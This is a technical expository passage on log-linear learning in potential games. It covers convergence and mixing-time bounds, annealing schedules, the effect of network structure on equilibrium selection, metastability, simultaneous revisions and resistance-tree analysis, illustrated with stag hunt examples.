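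In the two-player stag hunt, the condition holds only for β below 0.71, where the players hunt the stag together about a third of the time. With more players the condition becomes stricter, while the β needed to concentrate play on the best profile usually rises.

Some games have no barrier but still converge slowly because the target is hard to find. An example is the earlier game in which every player loses 1 if anybody chooses action 1. When two or more players are at 1, no single switch changes any payoff, so a player who revises picks each action with probability 1/2. Play wanders among the bad profiles until it comes within one switch of the good one. With 20 players there are more than a million profiles, and for large β the mixing time is above 260,000 rounds.

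When the group is large, no value of β makes log-linear learning both fast and accurate in this game. Auletta and colleagues show in their earlier paper that the mixing time is polynomial in the number of players n if β is at most a constant times log n. But at β = log 20, or about 3, play is in the good profile only 0.002% of the time. Raising β to 13.9 increases that share to half, by which point the mixing time is already exponential in n.

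In this game, action 0 is dominant, meaning it is at least as good as action 1 whatever the other players do. Auletta and colleagues show that in every game where each player has a dominant action, the mixing time is at most of order mⁿ × n log n, regardless of β. It can still grow without limit as players are added.

### A time guarantee for the best equilibrium

A mixing time does not by itself tell an engineer how long to run the rule, because the stationary distribution must also be good enough. Maddux and colleagues combine the two requirements. They take potential games with N players, A ≥ 4 actions each, and payoffs and potential between 0 and 1. For any ε between 0 and 1, they give a β and a number of rounds t after which the expected potential is within ε of its maximum:

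t ≥ (25 N² A⁵ / 16π²) × exp(4β) × (log log A^N + log β + 2 log(4/ε)).

The proof splits the permitted error ε into two halves. If β is large enough, the expected potential under the stationary distribution is within ε/2 of the maximum. The other ε/2 covers the difference in expected potential between play after t rounds and stationary play. Because the potential never exceeds 1, a total variation distance of at most ε/4 keeps that difference within ε/2.

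The proof bounds the convergence time using the log-Sobolev constant, which measures how fast play approaches the stationary distribution in relative entropy (the measure D from the section on the long-run distribution). An argument based on eigenvalues multiplies the relaxation time by log(1/μ_min), which grows in proportion to the number of players. The log-Sobolev argument replaces that factor with its logarithm, log log(1/μ_min), but requires a lower bound on the log-Sobolev constant. The lower bound used here contains the probability of the least likely profile and the cube of the probability of the least likely choice. Both probabilities can be as small as a multiple of exp(−β), so the time bound contains a factor of exp(4β).

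The theorem's bound grows much faster with β than the older bound of Auletta and colleagues, which contains exp(β) instead of exp(4β) when the potential lies between 0 and 1, and which does not require four actions. Suppose ten players have four actions each, a single profile has the highest potential, the gap Δ to the next-best profile is 0.1, and ε is 0.1. The theorem then requires a β of about 175 and about 10³¹⁰ rounds. With the same β, the older bound gives about 10⁸⁰ rounds. The game has only 1,048,576 profiles, so somebody who could observe the potential would find the best one far sooner by trying them all. Both times are worst-case guarantees, and play in a particular game can converge much faster.

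Maddux and colleagues emphasise that their convergence time is polynomial in 1/ε, whereas earlier guarantees for special classes of games were exponential in 1/ε. Their bound is polynomial only for a fixed gap Δ. The required β grows like log(1/ε)/Δ, so exp(4β) grows like (1/ε)^(4/Δ). Their summary of the theorem leaves out the 4. If Δ is 0.1, the degree of the polynomial is 40, and halving ε multiplies the bound by about a trillion.

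If ε is larger than Δ, their argument for the choice of β has the gap described earlier. The free-energy bound on β still applies, but it is proportional to 1/ε, so the resulting convergence time is exponential in 1/ε.

The bound is also exponential in the number of players. Maddux and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable without further assumptions, because finding a profile with nearly the highest potential is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. More directly, in the game where everybody loses if anyone chooses action 1, the mixing time of log-linear learning is exponential in the number of players at high β.

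Neither argument implies that any particular game converges slowly. In the stag hunt on a network, for example, the maximizer is always uniform and can be identified from θ. Convergence can also be much faster when players are interchangeable or the network is favourable.

Maddux and colleagues prove no lower bound and leave how tight their result is to future work. They suspect it may be loose, partly because a variant in which players compare only two actions per revision has the same guarantee up to a factor of 8.

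### Raising β over time

Players can start with a low β and raise it over time, so that they explore freely at first and settle later. Simulated annealing, a method for minimizing a function that imitates the slow cooling of a solid, uses the same idea. It lowers the temperature, and so raises β, according to a cooling schedule.

Bruce Hajek found out how slowly one must cool in 1988. *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for the probability of being at a global optimum to approach 1. Translated to a potential that players maximize, it involves a depth d*, the smallest drop in Φ that is enough to reach some potential maximizer from any profile. If β rises to infinity, play converges to the maximizers exactly when

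Σ_t exp(−d* β(t)) = ∞.

For the schedule β(t) = log(1 + t)/c, this means that c must be at least d*.

Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, explain the condition by treating each round as an attempt to escape a local optimum. If the optimum has depth d*, the attempt in round t succeeds with a probability of about exp(−d* β(t)). If these probabilities have a finite sum, only finitely many attempts succeed, and the process may stay stuck forever. If the sum is infinite, the process always escapes eventually.

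They also connect the condition to the relaxation time. Suppose β takes the values 1, 2, 3, and so on, staying at each value k for exp(kc) rounds. If there is a single maximizer, the relaxation time at β = k is about exp(kd*), so each stage lasts about exp(k(c − d*)) relaxation times. Play keeps up with the stationary distribution if c is above d*, because this number grows with k, and falls further and further behind if c is below d*, because it shrinks.

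In the two-player stag hunt with θ = 0.3, the barrier d* is 0.3. The fastest safe schedule of this form is therefore β(t) = log(1 + t)/0.3, which reaches 10 after about 20 rounds, 20 after about 400, and 50 after about 3.3 million. With c = 0.2 instead of 0.3, players who start at (0,0) would have a 22% chance of never trying the stag.

For 0.3 ≤ c < 0.7, play also leaves (1,1) only finitely often, so the players end up hunting the stag for good. For c ≥ 0.7, they keep leaving (1,1) forever, but less and less often, so the probability that they are there still approaches 1.

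When several profiles maximize the potential, the depth d* and the growth rate of the mixing time can differ. At θ = ½, both (0,0) and (1,1) have the highest potential. A mismatched pair can reach one of them without loss, so d* is 0, but the mixing time still grows like exp(0.5β) because play must cross between the two to spend equal time at each. A designer who would accept either equilibrium does not need to wait that long.

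Hajek's theorem concerns Metropolis-type processes, which propose a random change, accept it if it is no worse, and otherwise accept it with probability exp(−β × loss). For a choice between two actions, log-linear learning makes a losing switch with probability 1/(1 + exp(β × loss)), which is between half the Metropolis probability and all of it. A factor in this range does not affect whether the sum is finite, so the threshold of 0.3 also holds for log-linear learning in the stag hunt. With more actions, a direct move between two poor actions can be much rarer than under Metropolis, but a player can go through its best response without any additional drop in potential. *Path to Stochastic Stability* compares the two rules in potential games and finds that they have the same long-run behaviour.

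Players using a fixed β never stop making mistakes, so Tatarenko (2014), in *Log-linear learning*, studies the rule itself with a β that goes to infinity over time. The paper gives a way to set β that guarantees convergence in probability to the potential maximizers, both in games with finitely many actions and in games where players choose from a continuous range. According to Maddux and colleagues, Tatarenko's later work also gives a rate of convergence for a changing β, but the rate is asymptotic, so it does not determine how many rounds a particular game needs.

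Eventual convergence can still be very slow. Under the schedule with c = 0.3, the chance that the two hunters have not yet reached (1,1) falls roughly like 1/√t, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. A designer who does not know the barrier can always safely use the range of 0.7 for c, but β then reaches 10 only after about 1,100 rounds instead of 20.

Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis note that the probability that simulated annealing is not at an optimum after t steps falls like A/t^a for some constants A and a, but that these constants are often too unfavourable to prove that annealing is better than checking every state. If the goal is only to have visited an optimum at some point, a random walk eventually has the better guarantee, since its chance of failure falls exponentially with time. This comparison assumes that someone records the best state so far. Players in log-linear learning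 see their own payoffs but not the potential, so they would need an observer to tell them which profile to return to.

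## How networks and interchangeable players change the speed

The barrier that slows log-linear learning depends on who interacts with whom as well as on the payoffs. Suppose the players in the stag hunt with θ = 0.3 sit on a ring, each with two neighbours, and all hunt hares. The first player to switch to the stag loses 0.6. A neighbour who switches next has one partner hunting the stag, so it gains 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Each later player who joins at either end of the cluster also gains 0.4, except the last, who gains more. The barrier is therefore 0.6 regardless of the number of players.

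If every player is linked to every other, a player who switches to stag when k others already hunt it gains k − 0.3(N − 1). With 14 players, the first four to switch lose 3.9, 2.9, 1.9 and 0.9, and only the fifth gains. These losses add up to a barrier of 9.6, which grows roughly like θ²N²/2, where θ is 0.3 here.

Some of that growth arises because payoffs add up over neighbours, so players with more neighbours have more at stake. The table therefore also gives the barrier when players earn the average over their neighbours. If everybody has K neighbours, averaging has the same effect as dividing β by K.

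| Players | Ring, total payoffs | Complete network, total payoffs | Ring, average payoffs | Complete network, average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.6 | 9.6 | 0.3 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 456 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 45,060 | 0.3 | 45 |

With average payoffs and β = 20, a ring player surrounded by hare hunters tries the stag in 0.25% of its revisions. About two in three of these attempts grow into a lasting cluster, and each end of a cluster then advances by nearly one player in the time everybody takes to revise once. Clusters start independently all around the ring, so half of the players hunt the stag after roughly 20 revisions each, however long the ring is. On a complete network of 100 players with the same β, reaching half takes about 10¹⁵ revisions per player on average.

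In 1993 Glenn Ellison compared networks where everybody interacts with everybody to rings where each player has links to all players within a fixed distance. His players make mistakes at a constant rate. On a ring where that distance is 5 and θ is 0.3, the first three stag hunters in a cluster lose 3, 2 and 1 and the fourth breaks even, so the barrier is 6 for any number of players. Kreindler and Young explain in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* (2011) that a small close-knit group soon adopts the better action and keeps it even if outsiders do not, and that this happens in many places at once. Ellison concluded that history determines the outcome when everybody interacts with everybody, while selection by noise is a plausible prediction when people interact with a few neighbours.

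### A bound from the network's cutwidth

Auletta and colleagues bound the mixing time on any network by a number called the cutwidth. Put the players in a line, in any order, and count the links that pass over each gap between adjacent positions. The largest count is the width of that order, and the cutwidth χ is the smallest width that any order achieves. A ring has a cutwidth of 2, the network of two groups of four has 4, and a complete network has N²/4, rounded down. In the stag hunt, their bound is

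t_mix ≤ 2N³ × exp(χβ) × (Nβ max(θ, 1 − θ) + 1).

The proof connects any two profiles by changing the players' actions one at a time, in their order along the line. At each step, only the links that cross the current gap join players who have had their turn to players who have not. There are at most χ such links, and each contributes a factor of at most exp(β(θ + 1 − θ)) = exp(β).

The bound ignores any advantage one action has over the other. On a ring, its exponent is 2β for every θ, although the barrier at θ = 0.3 is only 0.6. For θ = ½, where neither action has an advantage, Auletta and colleagues prove that the mixing time on a ring is at least (1 + exp(β))/4 and at most of order exp(β) N log N. The upper bound uses the same comparison of two copies as the earlier bound for small β. When the copies differ in one player's action, only that player's two neighbours can spread the difference.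 Each neighbour's chance of choosing 1 differs between the copies by less than ½, so on average the copies get closer.

This argument works only when θ is near ½. At θ = 0.3 and β = 10, one neighbour's action can change a player's chance of choosing 1 by 98 percentage points, so the copies may drift apart. The ring theorem therefore does not cover the case where one equilibrium is better, even though growing clusters make selection fast there.

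The mixing time grows like exp(β × barrier), and for a complete network the barrier follows from the potential. The barrier is highest when neither action has an advantage. With an even number N of players, it is then N²/8, or 24.5 for 14 players.

### Why well-connected networks can slow an innovation

Coordination games on networks often serve as models of how an innovation spreads, with 1 standing for adoption. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, ask how long it takes until everybody has adopted the action with the higher potential. Their hitting time τ is the time after which the chance that this has not yet happened is at most 1/e, whatever the starting profile. For large β, they prove that

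τ = exp(βΓ* + o(β)),

where o(β) is a term that grows more slowly than β. In the stag hunt with θ below ½, if the players in a set S play 1 and all others play 0, the potential lies below that of all-0 by

½ × [links that leave S − (1 − 2θ) × summed neighbour counts in S].

Suppose the players switch from action 0 to action 1 one at a time, in the order that keeps the largest drop in potential along the way as small as possible. Montanari and Saberi call this drop the tilted cutwidth, a version of the cutwidth with a credit for the advantage of action 1. Γ* is the largest tilted cutwidth over all starting points where some players are still at 0 and the rest are already at 1.

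The speed depends on how the links are arranged as well as on how many neighbours each player has. If everyone has four neighbours and θ = 0.3, a new adopter changes the potential by the number of neighbours who have already adopted, minus 1.2. On a ring where each player's neighbours are the two nearest players on each side, the first two adopters lower the potential by 1.2 and 0.2 and the third raises it by 0.8, so the barrier is 1.4. If the links are random, a player's neighbours rarely know each other, so each later adopter usually has a link to only one earlier adopter and lowers the potential by 0.2. The potential keeps falling until the adopters are a sizeable part of the population.

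Montanari and Saberi prove the following for large networks, with probability close to one where the network is random.

| Network | Barrier as the number of players N grows |
|---|---|
| Players placed in a space of d dimensions, with links only up to a fixed distance | Bounded |
| Grid of d dimensions plus random links, with few long ones | At least of order log N / log log N |
| The same grid with many long links | At least proportional to N |
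| Random network with K neighbours each | At least proportional to N if θ is above 1/K |

In the first row, θ must be below ½. The two middle rows also require that action 1 does not have too large an advantage. In those rows, the chance of a link falls with distance ℓ as ℓ^(−r), and "few long ones" means r ≥ d. The condition θ > 1/K in the last row means that one adopting neighbour does not make adoption the best response. If one neighbour is enough, a single adopter can spread adoption through the whole network.

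In the second row, the new action spreads quickly at first, then stalls at small, tightly linked groups with few outside connections. Suppose 14 players are all linked to one another, and one of them also has a single link to a large population that already hunts the stag. With θ = 0.3 and total payoffs, the barrier for this last group is 8.9, compared with 9.6 if it had no outside link.

Disease, by contrast, spreads fastest through well-connected networks, as Kreindler and Young point out. One contact can be enough to infect a person, whereas a player in a coordination game may need several adopting neighbours at once. Extra links in the stag hunt can therefore raise the barrier to reaching the potential maximizer, even though, as Wang and colleagues prove, they increase the long-run share of time spent there. At the β that gives 14 players 90% coordination (3.7 on the ring, 0.54 on the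 complete network), exp(β × barrier) is about 9 on the ring and 180 on the complete network.

Montanari and Saberi extend the result for random networks beyond the logit rule to a class of noisy best-response rules that includes Ellison's constant error rate and simultaneous revision, as long as the advantage of the better action is small enough.

### Fast selection at moderate noise

These formulas describe the limit as β goes to infinity. At moderate β, the barrier alone overstates the expected time. For 100 fully linked players with average payoffs and β = 20, exp(β × barrier) is about 10⁴⁰, but the expected time is about 10¹⁷ rounds. The barrier reflects only one best route, and there are many equally good ones, because any of about 2.4 × 10²³ groups of 25 players could be the first 25 to adopt. At lower β, the number of routes can outweigh the barrier altogether.

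In their 2011 paper, Kreindler and Young study populations in which everybody responds to the whole group. Let f(x) be the chance that a revising player picks 1 when a share x of the others plays 1:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − θ))).

In a large population, the share of adopters rises when f(x) is above x and falls when it is below. The points where f(x) = x are the quantal response equilibria of the two-player game. When θ = 0.3 and β is below about 11, the only equilibrium is near full adoption, and play reaches it from any start in a number of revisions per player that does not depend on N. Above 11, there are three equilibria, and a population of hare hunters stays near the lowest one for a time that grows exponentially with N. Below β = 4, selection is fast for every θ below ½.

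Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, assume average payoffs and prove that moderate noise also makes selection fast on every network without isolated players. Suppose first that everybody has the same number of neighbours. If a share x of the players has adopted, the share of adopters among a player's neighbours, averaged over all players, is also x. This share may be 0 for some players and high for others, and because f is curved, the average of f over the players can differ from f(x). To cover the worst arrangement, they replace f by the highest convex curve that never exceeds it. The average of f over the players is at least the height of this curve at x. As long as the curve is above x, the expected number of adopters rises, wherever the adopters are.

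Let μ be the height of this curve at x = ½, minus ½. If μ is positive and all players have the same number of neighbours, the expected time until half of the population has adopted is below 0.42/μ revisions per player. If they have different numbers of neighbours, the limit is 1/μ, and each player counts in proportion to their number of neighbours. These limits hold whenever a player without adopting neighbours still adopts in at least 5% of revisions and the innovation's payoff gain is above 83%. In the stag hunt the gain is (1 − 2θ)/θ, so the second condition means that θ is below about 0.35. At θ = 0.3, the 5% condition allows a β of up to 9.8. At that β, μ is 0.012, so the expected time is below 83 revisions per player on any network, and below 35 if all players have the same number of neighbours.

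The convex curve stays above x until almost exactly the β at which f itself touches the diagonal, which is about 11 when θ = 0.3. The complete network is therefore close to the worst case for this problem, and rings and grids remain fast at much higher β.

Kreindler and Young illustrate the bound with a communication technology that is twice as good as the old one. If people reconsider once a week, and nine out of ten initially choose the best response, wide adoption takes less than seven months on any network in their model. They also show that normally distributed payoff shocks give similar thresholds, so the logit formula is not essential. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* extends the guarantee to directed networks and to several competing innovations.

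The guarantee is for a majority of players, and unanimous play needs a higher β. When payoffs are averaged over neighbours and θ = 0.3, players are unanimous in 90% of rounds only if β is at least roughly ln(10N)/0.7, which exceeds the limit of 9.8 at about 100 players. When payoffs are summed over neighbours, well-connected players make fewer mistakes, so the limit applies to β times the number of neighbours.

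### Interchangeable players

On a complete network, only the number of players choosing each action matters, not which players they are. With 100 players and two actions, there are about 10³⁰ profiles but only 101 counts. Standard log-linear learning still weights each count by the number of profiles that produce it. As a result, in the game where Φ is the number of players upstairs, all 100 players are upstairs in only 0.8% of rounds at β = 3.

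Shah and Shin (2010), in *Dynamics in Congestion Games*, changed the rule to remove this effect. As Borowski and Marden (2015) describe it in *Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games*, a player revises at a rate inversely proportional to the number of players taking the same action. Every action in use then has the same total revision rate, and the long-run probability of a count is proportional to exp(βΦ), without the extra factor. In the upstairs game at β = 3, everybody is upstairs 95% of the time for any large N. The drawback is that each player must know how many others share its action.

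Shah and Shin proved their result for games in which identical players each choose one of several parallel links and suffer from congestion. Borowski and Marden extend it to m groups, where players within a group are interchangeable but groups can have different actions and payoffs. Differences between groups can create new equilibria. In one of their examples, half of the n players choose between resources 1 and 2 and the other half between 2 and 3. The game has one equilibrium in which the groups use resources 1 and 2, with a total welfare of 2.5n, and another in which they use 2 and 3, with a welfare of 2n. If every player could choose any resource, only the first would be an equilibrium.

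Their theorem assumes a potential between 0 and 1 that changes by at most λ per unit of change in the shares of players at each action. With A actions in total, the expected potential is within ε of its maximum if (for λ ≥ ε/4)

β ≥ (4m(A − 1)/ε) × ln(8mAλ/ε)

and play has lasted for a time of at least

C × exp(3β) × N × ( log log (N+1)^(m(A−1)) + log β + 2 log(1/ε) ),

where C depends on m and A but not on N. Borowski and Marden call this roughly linear in N. But N players make about N revisions per unit of time here, so in rounds with one revision each, the bound grows like N² log log N.

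The upstairs game shows where N² comes from. If the potential equals the share of players upstairs and β is 10, then with 1,000 players each choice is almost a coin toss, with a 50.25% chance of going upstairs. On average, 90% of the players are still upstairs, because the few who are downstairs revise much more often. The number upstairs moves almost like a random walk, which needs on the order of N² steps to cross a range of N.

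The requirement on β is very conservative. For this game with ε = 0.1, the formula gives β = 175, which makes exp(3β) about 10²²⁸, although β = 10 is enough. Borowski and Marden acknowledge that a much smaller β often works. They also show that the time stays roughly linear if players join and leave the game, but they allow at most one such change in an interval whose length grows like exp(4β).

In the theorem of Maddux and colleagues, β depends on the gap Δ between the two highest values of the potential. For symmetric games, where all players are interchangeable, the modified rule replaces the number of profiles, A^N, in the condition on β with the number of possible counts of players per action, which is at most (N+1)^(A−1). For fixed A and Δ, the time is then polynomial in both N and 1/ε. This helps only if Δ does not shrink as N grows. If the potential depends smoothly on the shares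 of players choosing each action, moving one player changes it by at most 2λ/N. Δ is then no larger than 2λ/N, and the degree of the polynomial rises with N.

The table compares these guarantees in rounds, counting one revision per round. A is the number of actions per player in the first row and the total number of actions in the other rows.

| Game and rule | Growth with N | Growth with A | Growth with 1/ε |
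|---|---|---|---|
| Any potential game, standard rule (Maddux and colleagues) | Exponential | Polynomial, degree about 5 + 4N/Δ | Polynomial, degree about 4/Δ |
| One group, modified rule (Shah and Shin) | N² log log N | Exponential in A log A | Exponential in (1/ε) log(1/ε) |
| m groups, modified rule (Borowski and Marden) | N² log log N | Exponential in mA log(mA) | Exponential in (m/ε) log(m/ε) |
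| One group, modified rule, β chosen from Δ | Polynomial, degree about 2 + 3(A − 1)/Δ | Exponential | Polynomial, degree about 3/Δ |

In congestion games, too, play can reach an equilibrium long before it mixes. *On the Inefficiency Ratio of Stable Equilibria in Congestion Games* (Asadpour and Saberi, 2009) studies how long the standard rule takes to reach a Nash equilibrium in a class of such games. If identical jobs choose among identical machines, they can always reach a balanced assignment without any job accepting a loss, because a job on an overloaded machine gains by leaving. Moving from one perfectly balanced assignment to another requires a job to accept a loss of 1. The mixing time therefore grows like exp(β), but an operator who cares only about the loads doesn't need to wait for mixing.

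### Play that looks settled

When mixing takes too long, the long-run distribution is a poor guide to what an observer will see. In the fully linked population of 100 with average payoffs and β = 20, if all players start by hunting hares, an average of 0.26% of them hunt the stag for about 10¹⁷ rounds. This is close to the lowest quantal response equilibrium, at 0.3%, whereas nearly everybody hunts the stag in the long-run distribution.

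Physicists call this behaviour metastability. In *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*, Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2011) call a distribution (ε, T)-metastable if play that starts from it stays within total variation distance ε of it for at least T rounds. The pseudo-mixing time is the number of rounds play needs to get within ε of that distribution from a given profile. A few metastable distributions can usefully describe slow play if each has a short pseudo-mixing time from some starting profiles.

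They prove that such descriptions exist for coordination games on two networks. On a complete network with θ = ½, each unanimous profile is metastable for longer than any polynomial in N if β, applied to total payoffs, grows faster than log N / N. Play that starts with a large enough majority for one action reaches that action's unanimous profile in polynomial time.

On a ring, play from any start approaches a mixture of the two unanimous profiles in polynomial time. If θ is ½, each profile's probability is close to the share of players who started with its action. A player at the border between two blocks has one neighbour of each kind and picks either action with probability ½, so on average the number of stag hunters neither rises nor falls until everyone plays the same action. A population that starts with 30% stag hunters ends up unanimous for the stag about 30% of the time and stays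 there until mistakes start a new cluster. If one action has an advantage, a fixed number of initial adopters is nearly certain to spread it to everyone. At θ = 0.3 and β = 10 (with total payoffs), a cluster of two adjacent stag hunters dies out about 0.6% of the time.

The distribution of play can also be stable while players keep changing their actions. Auletta and colleagues find such a metastable distribution in a game where all players want to take the same action. Play keeps to this distribution for a long time, although it quickly leaves every small set of profiles.

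Ferraioli and Ventre (2012), in *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games*, construct a potential game with no metastable distributions that last this long as the number of players grows. They also prove that games whose potential keeps essentially the same shape for any number of players, which they call asymptotically well-behaved, have a metastable distribution for every starting profile and every β. An example is a potential that is highest when everybody agrees, lowest at an even split, and falls steadily in between. Play reaches these distributions in polynomial time if β is not too large relative to the inverse of the biggest change in potential that one player can cause. For higher β, the rule is close to best-response play, which in some potential games may take more than polynomial time to reach an equilibrium.

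## Simultaneous moves, restricted choices and payoff-only feedback

Most of the results so far assume that only one player revises per round, and that this player can choose any of its actions and knows the payoff each would give. Marden and Shamma consider these assumptions unrealistic for groups of machines and devised variants of log-linear learning that relax them.

### Both players revise every round

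If both hunters revise in every round, each responding to the other's previous move, then with θ = 0.3 they much more often fail to coordinate than if they take turns.

| β | Revisions | Share of time at (1,1) | Share of time at (0,0) | Share of time at a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One player | 37.5% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| 1 | Both players | 31.6% | 19.2% | 49.2% |
| 5 | One player | 83.6% | 11.3% | 5.1% |
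| 5 | Both players | 74.2% | 1.9% | 23.9% |
| 10 | One player | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 10 | Both players | 96.3% | 0.04% | 3.7% |

The extra mismatches come from players who swap roles. If player 1 hunts the stag and player 2 the hare, each switches to match the other's last choice, so they remain mismatched. At β = 10 a mismatch lasts about 21 rounds on average, compared with about one round if they take turns. At β = 5 the average total payoff falls from 1.16 to 0.97.

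Each player still hunts the stag as often as before, 86% of the time at β = 5. Player 1's choice in one round depends on player 2's choice in the previous round, which depends on player 1's choice in the round before that. Play therefore splits into two separate sequences of choices, and the two actions in any one round belong to different sequences. In the long run, those two actions are independent of each other.

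At θ = ½ each player hunts stag half of the time, independently of the other, so every profile has probability ¼ at every β. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games*, prove this for all two-player coordination games in which neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. Raising β in such a game doesn't improve coordination. It only slows convergence, because the mixing time still grows like exp(0.5β).

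The same reasoning covers any bipartite network, where players form two sides with links only between the sides, such as a ring with an even number of players. Players on the same side don't affect each other, so redrawing all their actions at once in response to the other side is a valid step of Gibbs sampling. Auletta and colleagues prove that on these networks the average number of players at each action is the same under simultaneous revision as under one-at-a-time revision. On other networks the averages can differ, and the difference depends on β and on how far the network is from bipartite. It can be small. On a triangle with θ = 0.3 and β = 1, players hunt the stag 65.7% of the time if all three revise together and 65.4% if they take turns.

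They also find that when all players revise at once, detailed balance holds only if the potential is a sum of terms that each involve two players. The stag hunt on a network has such a potential, but the game in which everybody loses 1 if anybody chooses action 1 does not when there are three or more players, because its potential depends jointly on all their actions.

### Resistance trees

Without detailed balance, the long-run distribution usually has no simple formula, but one can still find the stochastically stable profiles with a method that Peyton Young published in 1993.

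The method starts by assigning each move a resistance r, meaning that the move's probability is of order exp(−βr) as β grows. In log-linear learning, a player who takes an action with a payoff w below that of a best response adds w to the resistance, so a best response adds nothing. If several players revise in the same round, their losses add up because they choose independently.

In a tree rooted at profile z, every other profile has exactly one outgoing arrow, and following the arrows from any profile leads to z. The resistance of the tree is the sum of its arrows' resistances. In a finite Markov chain with a single stationary distribution, the long-run probability of z is proportional to the sum, over all trees rooted at z, of the product of each tree's arrow probabilities. As β grows, the trees with the lowest resistance dominate that sum. The stochastically stable profiles are therefore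 the roots of the trees with the lowest resistance overall.

For the two hunters who both revise every round, with θ = 0.3, the cheapest trees are as follows.

| Root | Arrows and their resistances | Total |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | (0,0)→(1,0): 0.3; (1,0)→(0,1): 0; (0,1)→(1,1): 0.3 | 0.6 |
| (1,0) | (0,0)→(1,0): 0.3; (1,1)→(1,0): 0.7; (0,1)→(1,0): 0 | 1.0 |
| (0,0) | (1,1)→(1,0): 0.7; (1,0)→(0,1): 0; (0,1)→(0,0): 0.7 | 1.4 |

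The tree for (0,1) mirrors the one for (1,0). Only (1,1) is stochastically stable. The differences between the totals give the rates at which the other profiles become rarer relative to (1,1) as β grows, which are exp(−0.4β) for each mismatch and exp(−0.8β) for (0,0). At θ = ½ all four totals are 1, so all four profiles are stochastically stable.

Trees give a second proof that only potential maximizers are stochastically stable under the standard rule. Suppose a player switches from profile a to profile b. The resistance is the player's best available payoff minus u(b), and the resistance of the switch back is the same best payoff minus u(a). The best payoff cancels, so the two resistances differ by u(a) − u(b), which equals Φ(a) − Φ(b). Take a minimum-resistance tree rooted at a profile a that does not maximize the potential, and reverse its path from a maximizer a* to a. This gives a tree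 rooted at a* whose resistance is lower by Φ(a*) − Φ(a), so a cannot be stochastically stable. Hasanbeig and Pavel (2018), in *From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log-Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning*, write out this reversal step by step for a related rule. The argument depends on the best payoff cancelling, which can fail when players move simultaneously or have restricted choices.

### Random groups of players

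Revising all the time is an extreme case. Suppose instead that each player independently revises with a small fixed probability ω, so that two players only occasionally revise in the same round. Even this can change which equilibrium is selected. Take three players with two actions each, who all receive the same payoff:

| | Players 1 and 2 both at 0 | One of them at 1 | Both at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
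| Player 3 at 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Player 3 at 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

There are two equilibria, everybody at 0 and everybody at 1, and the first has the higher potential. If players revise one at a time, leaving the first has a resistance of 6 and leaving the second has a resistance of 4.

If players revise independently, players 1 and 2 can both switch to 1 in the same round. Each loses only 1 in payoff, calculated against the other's old action, so the move has a resistance of 2. The resulting payoff is 0. If player 3 revises next, it switches to 1, and play reaches the worse equilibrium. The way back still has a resistance of 4, so the worse equilibrium is selected in the long run.

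The effect is strong even when players rarely revise at the same time. With ω = 1%, players 1 and 2 revise together in one round out of 10,000. Yet at β = 5 the group spends about 98% of its time at the worse equilibrium, compared with about 99% at the better one when one player revises per round.

Marden and Shamma solve this by making revisions rarer as β grows. Each player revises with probability ω = exp(−βm), where m is a constant, and then follows the ordinary softmax formula. Every revising player now adds m to the resistance of a move. The three-player game has eight profiles, so a tree has seven arrows and a resistance of at least 7m, or at least 8m if it includes a joint move. If m exceeds the total losses on the one-at-a-time tree with the least resistance, joint moves never appear in the minimum-resistance tree, and the argument for one-at-a-time revision applies again.

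In the example, the minimum-resistance tree rooted at the better equilibrium has resistance 7m + 4, and the tree with the joint move has resistance 8m + 2, so the better equilibrium is selected if m > 2. For such m, at β = 5, each player revises less than once in 22,000 rounds on average. The players no longer need anyone to assign turns, but they are idle almost all the time.

Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, characterize the stochastically stable profiles for any way of assigning revisions. Let the revising group be J with some fixed probability q(J), for any collection of groups that leaves nobody out forever. They label each arrow of a tree with a group that can make the move, and define its waste as

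Σ_{j in J} (best payoff available to j − payoff of the action j takes),

with both payoffs calculated against the others' old actions. The sum includes members of J who keep their action although another would pay more. A profile is stochastically stable exactly if no other profile has a tree with less total waste. The probabilities q(J) don't matter, as long as they stay fixed. What matters is which groups can revise at all, which is why a 1% chance of revising did as much damage to the limit as a 50% chance would.

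How much can go wrong depends on the game. If every equilibrium of a potential game is strict, meaning that each player has a single best response there, and every player sometimes revises alone, then only equilibria can be stochastically stable. To see this, take a tree rooted at some other profile, add a path of single best responses from there to an equilibrium, which costs nothing, and delete the arrow that left the equilibrium, which had a positive waste. (Ties remove this protection, as in the load balancing example where all jobs can jump to the same machine without a mistake.)

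*Robust stochastic stability* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2015) shows that log-linear learning selects potential maximizers, regardless of which players revise at each step, in symmetric two-action games where a player's incentive to choose 1 rises with the number of others who do. The stag hunt in which every player is linked to every other belongs to this class. The three-player example does not, because when player 3 chooses 0, players 1 and 2 each have less incentive to choose 1 if the other does.

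### When players can move only a short way

A robot can step to a neighbouring square but cannot jump across the room. Shamma (2010), in *Learning Dynamics and Equilibrium Selection*, shows with a small example what this does to log-linear learning. Two players receive the same payoff:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| D | 10 | −10 | −10 |

The row player can always choose U or D. The column player can only stay or move to an adjacent column, so it cannot go from L to R in one step. The potential is highest at (D,L), where it is 10. (U,R) is also an equilibrium, with a potential of 9.

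Without the restriction, the easiest way out of (U,R) is for the column player to switch to L, which loses 9. The row player then switches to D and gains 10. The easiest way out of (D,L) is for the row player to switch to U, which loses 10. So (D,L) is harder to leave by 1, which is exactly the difference in potential.

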